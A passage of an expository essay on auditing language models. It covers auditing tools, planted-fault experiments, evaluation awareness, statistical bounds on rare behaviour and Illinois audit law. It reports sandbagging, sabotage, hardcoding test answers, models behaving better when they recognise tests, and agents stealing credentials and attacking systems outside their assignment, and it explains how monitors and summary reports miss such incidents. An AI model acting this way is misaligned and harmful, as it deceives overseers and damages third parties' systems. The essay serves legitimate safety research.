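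The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with this alone and with some of the additional tools:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|:---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| First words of the model's answer, chosen by a helper | 51.6% |
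| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model, which writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. The three best tools all use a helper, and none needs access to the audited model's internals. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. The helper's prompts didn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit, so some of the improvement may come from asking more questions rather than better ones.

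Some of it also comes from the training data. The best tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. When given raw text to continue, such a model may write documents like those it was trained on, which describe the fault. An auditor can therefore recover part of the training data without access to it. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations.

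Five of the tools read or altered activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They barely changed the rate on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, and they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that had the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

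### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

Some tools produced the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap". One cause is that the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

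Tools can also distract the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent spent its time following up. Summaries from Petri, an automated program for behavioural audits, led it to focus on suspicions such as self-preservation. It then asked the model about a third as many questions as without the summaries, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

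In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the program. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

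Internal tools helped in some cases. For one version of a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools with a helper. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

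The agent's limits may explain part of the gap. A more capable auditor might make better use of a list of features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its results to matter less as agents improve.

### Questions answered from activations

A list of features is hard to interpret, so researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such an oracle on a model trained to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers identified both the goal of the game and the secret word.

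Activation oracles are trained on varied tasks, such as answering questions about a text from a model's activations or predicting the words before and after those activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training made the oracles better, including at detecting faults unlike anything they were trained on. In the AuditBench study, activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals. With them, the agent found the model's scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

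It is hard to tell whether an oracle reads anything from the activations that the text doesn't already show. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that activations contain a great deal of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer as any reader of it would. In the word game, for example, a reader might guess "tree" from the hints. Such an oracle would score well but give no new information to an auditor who already has the transcript. The paper proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task, which nobody has yet found.

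A related approach doesn't need a second model. In April 2026, Anthropic described introspection adapters, small trained additions that make a model report what it learned during fine-tuning. The adapters also worked on models fine-tuned very differently from the ones used to train them.

### Saboteurs and hidden abilities

Real audits combine automated tests with human judgement, and Anthropic has tested this combination too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts of simulated work, with scores and a written report. An auditor who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, without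 knowing which versions were harmless.

The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated report alone was enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in the overall report and the average scores because all five models also misbehaved in various minor ways, which obscured the serious incidents. The auditor found the saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

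The report and the average scores summarise 2,100 transcripts, and they lost the cases that mattered most. More reading fixed this, without any use of the model's internals. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their intentions, and one had written in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say their result doesn't cover saboteurs that hide their intentions or recognise a test.

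Auditors did worse when the fault was a hidden ability. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify such models, and auditors who could only converse with the models failed. Further training could bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging.

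### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these experiments depend on planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations, which may make their models too easy to audit. They also trained the models not to confess, which makes them harder to audit. Nobody knows whether natural faults would be concealed as thoroughly.

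A planted fault may also differ in kind from one that arises in ordinary training. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a forum post by the researchers about their study, suggests that some detection methods may have worked because the models in some sense represented themselves as sandbagging. A model that came to underperform during ordinary training might have no such representation. Some of the study's sandbagging models probably also differed too little from harmless models that hadn't shown their full ability.

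The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* edited the prompts behind models' mistakes and odd choices to find what had caused them. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names had led a model to make a coding error. The paper also tested whether tools for reading a model's internals could help predict the effects of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences.

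None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, predictors from three model families and various ways of encouraging better use of the tools. The tools sometimes helped, but misleading or irrelevant readings cancelled out the gains. In the coding case, one reported that the model was probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus see that the names had misled it. The tools usually reported the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never reported whether that part of the prompt had caused the behaviour.

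The researchers had chosen these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with planted faults. The results here suggest that success on planted faults doesn't carry over reliably to natural ones, but the task was also different. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, and a single word from an oracle may be enough to suggest it. Here the behaviour was already known, and the task was to find its cause. The tools may still be useful for suggesting what to look for.

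### What developers report about released models

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The cards from 2026 include audits of models whose faults nobody knew in advance. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the behavioural finding that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also reports, based on the model's internals, that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

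*Would this change your answer?*, some of whose authors work at Anthropic, advises caution about claims of this kind, noting that they usually imply something about behaviour. For instance, if Mythos 5 knew that it was breaking the rules, one might expect that stating them more clearly would do little good. That is a prediction about the effect of editing a prompt, and the tools gave no advantage on such predictions. The paper recommends treating a tool's reading as suggestive until somebody has tested it by changing the prompt or the activations. It also notes that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

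The researchers' own test doesn't establish whether the tools work on the behaviours described in system cards. Those behaviours tend to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model might represent them more clearly than the cause of a coding mistake. But the researchers don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on the simpler cases, where anyone can check the answer.

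OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra's alignment come mainly from the model's behaviour and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks by the company's staff. For each task, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued from the same point, while another language model simulated the responses of their tools. A monitoring program then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one of the flagged cases, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read messages.

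The developers express different degrees of confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had judged "very low". OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol, but adds that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI also wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

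### Evaluation awareness

These conclusions assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. It might not if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is, or may be, in a test. The simplest measure of this is how often the model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's did so in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at the second-highest reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

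In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests and testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better record in the coding simulation. It excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models didn't mention could still explain the difference. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it doesn't always express. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

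Researchers with access to a model's activations can test whether unspoken awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They can suppress its internal representation of "this is a test", much as they remove a refusal direction, and see what changes. When Anthropic did this in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive. Its normal test results had therefore probably made it look more honest than it would be when that representation is inactive. An auditor who can only converse with a model can make the tests more realistic, but can't suppress the representation directly. As in the refusal experiments, though, suppressing one representation may leave others that have the same effect.

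An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. It also objects that most of the automated evaluators belong to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review argues that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

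### Would a short description have predicted the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, were central to the incident. Based on later tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That claim does not address whether anyone could have predicted what the model would do without those safeguards.

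After the attack, OpenAI wrote a test for this tendency. In each exercise, the agent had to break into an assigned target and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and put a second secret string in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack but could break into more easily. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

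A one-line description would therefore have been useful: "When its assigned problem is too hard, Sol often attacks other systems that might hold the answer." This describes more than half of the runs in this test, but OpenAI developed the test only after the incident. To write that sentence beforehand, somebody would have had to watch the agents fail repeatedly at nearly impossible problems while a forbidden shortcut was available. Tests with easier tasks might not have revealed the behaviour.

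Astra's results show that such a description can fail when the test conditions change. OpenAI's test suggested that Astra doesn't attack systems outside its assignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it used fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

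With one added condition, the summary would cover both results: Astra stays within its assignment unless the internet seems open and nobody has clearly forbidden it. The summary would still be short, and the auditors found the condition by varying the situation rather than by examining the internals.

However, Astra's chain of thought frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. Perhaps it attacked only when it had concluded that nobody could be harmed. Both explanations fit the 60 runs, but they imply different behaviour on real systems. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much the suspicion affected Astra's actions. One way to test this would be to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Even if the suspicion explains the attacks, that would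 be only partly reassuring. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their assignments.

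## Does irreducibility block an audit or only make it more expensive?

Even if a model is computationally irreducible, auditors can still run it. OpenAI and AISI learned a good deal about Sol and Astra without a complete description of either model by running them many times, counting what happened and changing the conditions. How much irreducibility limits auditors depends on which of the four audit questions they are asking.

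### Showing that a disposition exists

Irreducibility doesn't stop an auditor from showing that a disposition exists, because the auditor only needs examples that hold up under repeated and varied prompts.

Other people can check the finding faster than the model produced it. The model has to generate a 1,000-token answer one token at a time, but once the text exists, a computer can calculate the model's probabilities for all 1,000 tokens in parallel.

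Finding the prompt takes the most work, and how strongly a failed search counts as evidence depends on the method used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate this. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful output from 90% of models with a certain fault and from 10% of models without it. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model has the fault fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails with 10% of models that have the fault and 90% of those that don't. If the team can get harmful output from 90% of both kinds, a failure leaves the odds unchanged.

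Kaur made these rates up as an illustration. Auditing games with planted faults can supply real ones. In AuditBench, the agent found the fault in 58% of runs when using its best tool. But its success rate varied greatly between models, so ten failures in a row may mean only that the fault is of a kind the agent rarely finds.

### The rule of three

An auditor can estimate how often a behaviour occurs on a known source of inputs by drawing inputs at random and counting. Let p be the true rate. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

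(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, an auditor needs about three million trials in which it never appears, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs at that rate, yet it would occur about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

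The number of trials depends on neither the model's size nor its reducibility. Irreducibility affects only how much computation each trial takes, since each one requires a full run of the model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, generating three million answers of 1,000 tokens each takes roughly 1/15,000 of the computation used in training. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion behaviour takes three billion answers, or about 1/15 of the training computation. A developer can afford the first test easily and the second with some difficulty. Someone also has to judge the answers, and if the program used for this misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

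Published safety tests are much smaller. AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, has 520. Kaur asks how well a clean result on a set of that size distinguishes a given rate of harm from half that rate. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence.

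Kaur also calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts outweighs a single observed failure once the higher rate is above about one in 750. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the higher rate is 1%, it implies about five failures, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate. A single failure favours the higher rate, and so conflicts with a clean result, only when the higher rate is below about one in 375.

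### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer runs

Two research teams have found ways to learn about rare behaviour with far fewer runs than the rule of three requires. Neither method needs a description of the model. Mechanistic estimates might one day do the same, but they don't yet work on trained language models.

The first method reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model answers a particular request harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models the same 313 harmful requests over and over. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but after 10,000 tries it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The team then used importance sampling, steering the model towards harmful answers, and matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times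 fewer samples. The method uses the model's activations, so here white-box access does reduce the sampling an audit needs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave on many more prompts than they had tested. Every prompt has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, and researchers can measure p even when the model has not yet given one. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the largest p. As the number of prompts grows, the largest p tends to grow too.

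Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a simple law, in which −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, it reaches 3.1 at 10,000 prompts and 2.0 at 100,000, which correspond to p of about 5% and 13%. In practice, the researchers fitted this curve to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test set and extended it.

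The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error across all of them was a factor of about 50. The average absolute error was still below two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were very small. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the kind of error that would mislead a developer into releasing a dangerous model.

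The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. But the researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and they always drew the new prompts from the same source as the old ones. Irreducibility allows a coarse law like theirs, since the law doesn't predict any single answer.

### Proving that a behaviour never occurs

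An auditor cannot show that a model lacks a behaviour by trying every prompt, because there are 10^40 prompts of just eight tokens. This would be true even if the model were perfectly reducible. When there are few possible inputs, however, an auditor can try them all. For example, if a model only reads a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes, the auditor can run it on all 1,048,576 possible forms.

For larger sets of inputs, the auditor needs an argument that covers many of them at once. Irreducibility makes such arguments harder to find but doesn't exclude them. Rule 110, for example, never produces the pattern 01010.

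Undecidability doesn't rule out methods that work on particular systems either. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet people still build reliable calculators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who think predicting advanced AI may be impossible, accept this, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a given system is safe.

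Their own argument is about intelligence. They suggest that no agent can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a simple program could predict whether a highly intelligent system will do harm, the system could run that program on itself and know the outcome in advance, so they conclude that no such program can exist. But people often know part of the outcome before they deliberate. For example, someone who hasn't decided what to cook for guests can still be sure they won't poison them. The argument also concerns certainty, whereas an audit reports a level of confidence.

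A partial account of a system's structure can reduce the amount of testing an audit needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) shows this for ordinary software, using a safety monitor that reads a number x. A theorem prover shows in one step that the monitor works for every x below 50, which covers 99.43% of the inputs it meets in use. For larger values, the code contains a condition that the prover can't handle, so the tester samples only those values. Confirming an overall failure rate below one in a million then takes about 17,000 runs without a failure, instead of three million.

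On 126 programs from a public collection, their tool found an exact answer for 59 and a range for the rest. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a language model over a large region of prompts. The proofs for Max-of-4 had already become weak in a network with about 8,300 weights.

Auditors may have more success checking the software around a model than the model itself. If an agent can make payments only through a program that rejects any sum above $100, a proof that the program enforces this limit holds whatever the model writes. The proof doesn't establish what the model intends, and the guarantee fails if the agent finds a way to pay that the proof didn't cover. Park and Cheng both recommended restrictions of this sort. Cryptographic results show that no efficient inspection can detect some planted behaviours, but these results concern models that somebody deliberately built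 to hide something.

### When a rough cause is enough

A rough account of the cause is enough if it tells the auditor what to change. In AISI's test, clearer instructions cut Astra's attacks on outside targets from 12% of runs to 0.4%, and a developer can act on that without understanding the model's weights. Sometimes the auditor also needs a limited look inside the model. If a model agrees with mistaken users, for example, a linear probe may show whether its activations contain the right answer, which affects how to repair it.

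Irreducibility makes causes slower to find, because the auditor has to run the model again after each change. When the behaviour is common, a small number of runs is enough. Fifty under each of AISI's two instructions would usually have revealed a difference as large as the one it found. Rare behaviour requires far more runs, with around 50 million of each version needed to show that a change halves a one-in-a-million rate. It takes less work to find a situation in which the behaviour is common and study it there, but the behaviour may have a different cause elsewhere.

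An auditor needs more than a rough cause when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every case tried so far but different behaviour in cases that matter. One example is whether Astra attacked because it thought the targets were simulated. To settle this, the auditor needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, and may need access to the model's activations to run it.

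### When more testing stops helping

Everything so far assumes that the trials resemble real use. If they don't, a larger budget may not help, and an audit that was only slow becomes impossible in practice.

If a faulty model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, it passes every trial, just as a sound model would, so three million clean results provide no more evidence than one. Kaur argues the same point in terms of information, showing that if the model uses a single strategy for tests, no number of tests can reveal more than that strategy lets through. If the model fails to recognise the test in 1% of trials, only 30,000 of the three million count, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The auditor usually doesn't know that percentage, because a model's output doesn't always indicate that it has recognised a test.

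Unfamiliar inputs weaken the bound in a similar way. If one in 1,000 test prompts was in Swahili, three million clean trials include only 3,000 in Swahili, so the bound for Swahili is one in 1,000. If the developer then launches the model in a service where half the prompts are in Swahili, the overall bound becomes about one in 2,000. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

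Irreducibility makes auditing hardest for long runs with tools, because each trial may take hours and a million tokens. Three million trials of that length would take at least a fifteenth of the training computation. Evaluators therefore often split a long task into steps and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record of no failures in these separate tests proves.

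Suppose an agent failed all ten trials at each of the four steps in a dangerous task. If its true success rate were 8.8% at every step, it would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty trials. At that rate, its chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a run of four could start at 166 points in 169 attempts at a step, so its chance of completing the task is at most about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for just 10 attempts. An auditor who doesn't know whether the agent can save its work could therefore misjudge the safe number of attempts by a factor of about 17.

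Even those figures depend on the assumption that no step is more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared position, whatever happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check this. Suppose that in 1% of runs something convinces the agent that its surroundings are simulated, and that it then succeeds at every step. Separate tests of two steps would each show a success rate of 1%, which suggests a rate of one in 10,000 for both together, when the true rate is one in 100.

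Finally, a model may be replaced before its audit is finished. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and has since published system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Results don't carry over reliably from one model to the next, as the contrast between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's test showed. Fast replacement is less of a problem for sampling than for studying mechanisms. With enough hardware, a developer can quickly rerun three million prompts on a new model, while researchers needed almost two years to fill the gaps in their account of a network that does addition.

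### What should the law require?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses irreducibility to argue that rules demanding perfect explainability will age badly. He was responding to a US Senate policy roadmap, which suggested that the opacity of some AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. Ball compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. He argues that such systems arise from a long search for whatever works, and that people can almost never give a rational account of them. Following Wolfram, he expects a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it.

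Ball's premise is too broad, because whether somebody designed a system doesn't determine how long its description must be. His own examples of undesigned order include crystals, and a physicist can describe the structure of a salt crystal in a sentence. But his conclusion still holds, because Rao's theorem shows that a description much shorter than the model must be wrong somewhere. Ball also expects engineers to make models fairly, perhaps very, predictable. An auditor who works to a stated error rate needs no more than that, so his argument counts against demands for full explanation but not against most auditing.

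Auditors can instead make a bounded claim and say what it covers. For example, they could write, "In three million conversations drawn at random from last month's use, a judge that catches 90% of answers giving instructions for a weapon found none from this version of the model. The rate in conversations of that kind is therefore below about 1.1 in a million, with 95% confidence." Anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the claim doesn't cover next year's users or a model that recognised the test.

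Kaur defends bounded claims of this sort against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But the worst harms may be too rare for benchmarks to detect. Even if 100,000 prompts produce no harm, that result is only about twice as likely when the true rate of harm is one in 140,000 as when it is one in 70,000. For rarer harms, Kaur would require other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. A bounded claim can also mislead if the developer chooses the inputs, so someone independent should choose them or at least check them.

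Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits but doesn't require auditors to explain a model. Illinois is unique in requiring these audits, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have otherwise similar regimes without them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year.

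The auditor examines the company more than the model. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that requires the framework, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and list the methods used and information reviewed. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Failing to have the audit done can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

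Irreducibility does not prevent any of this, because an auditor doesn't need to predict what the model will do to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. The weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds, but it prescribes neither the thresholds nor the number of trials, so a developer could comply fully with a vague framework. If a developer chose to commit to a bounded claim, with a stated rate and confidence, the law would require it to keep that commitment, and the auditor would have to report any material failure.
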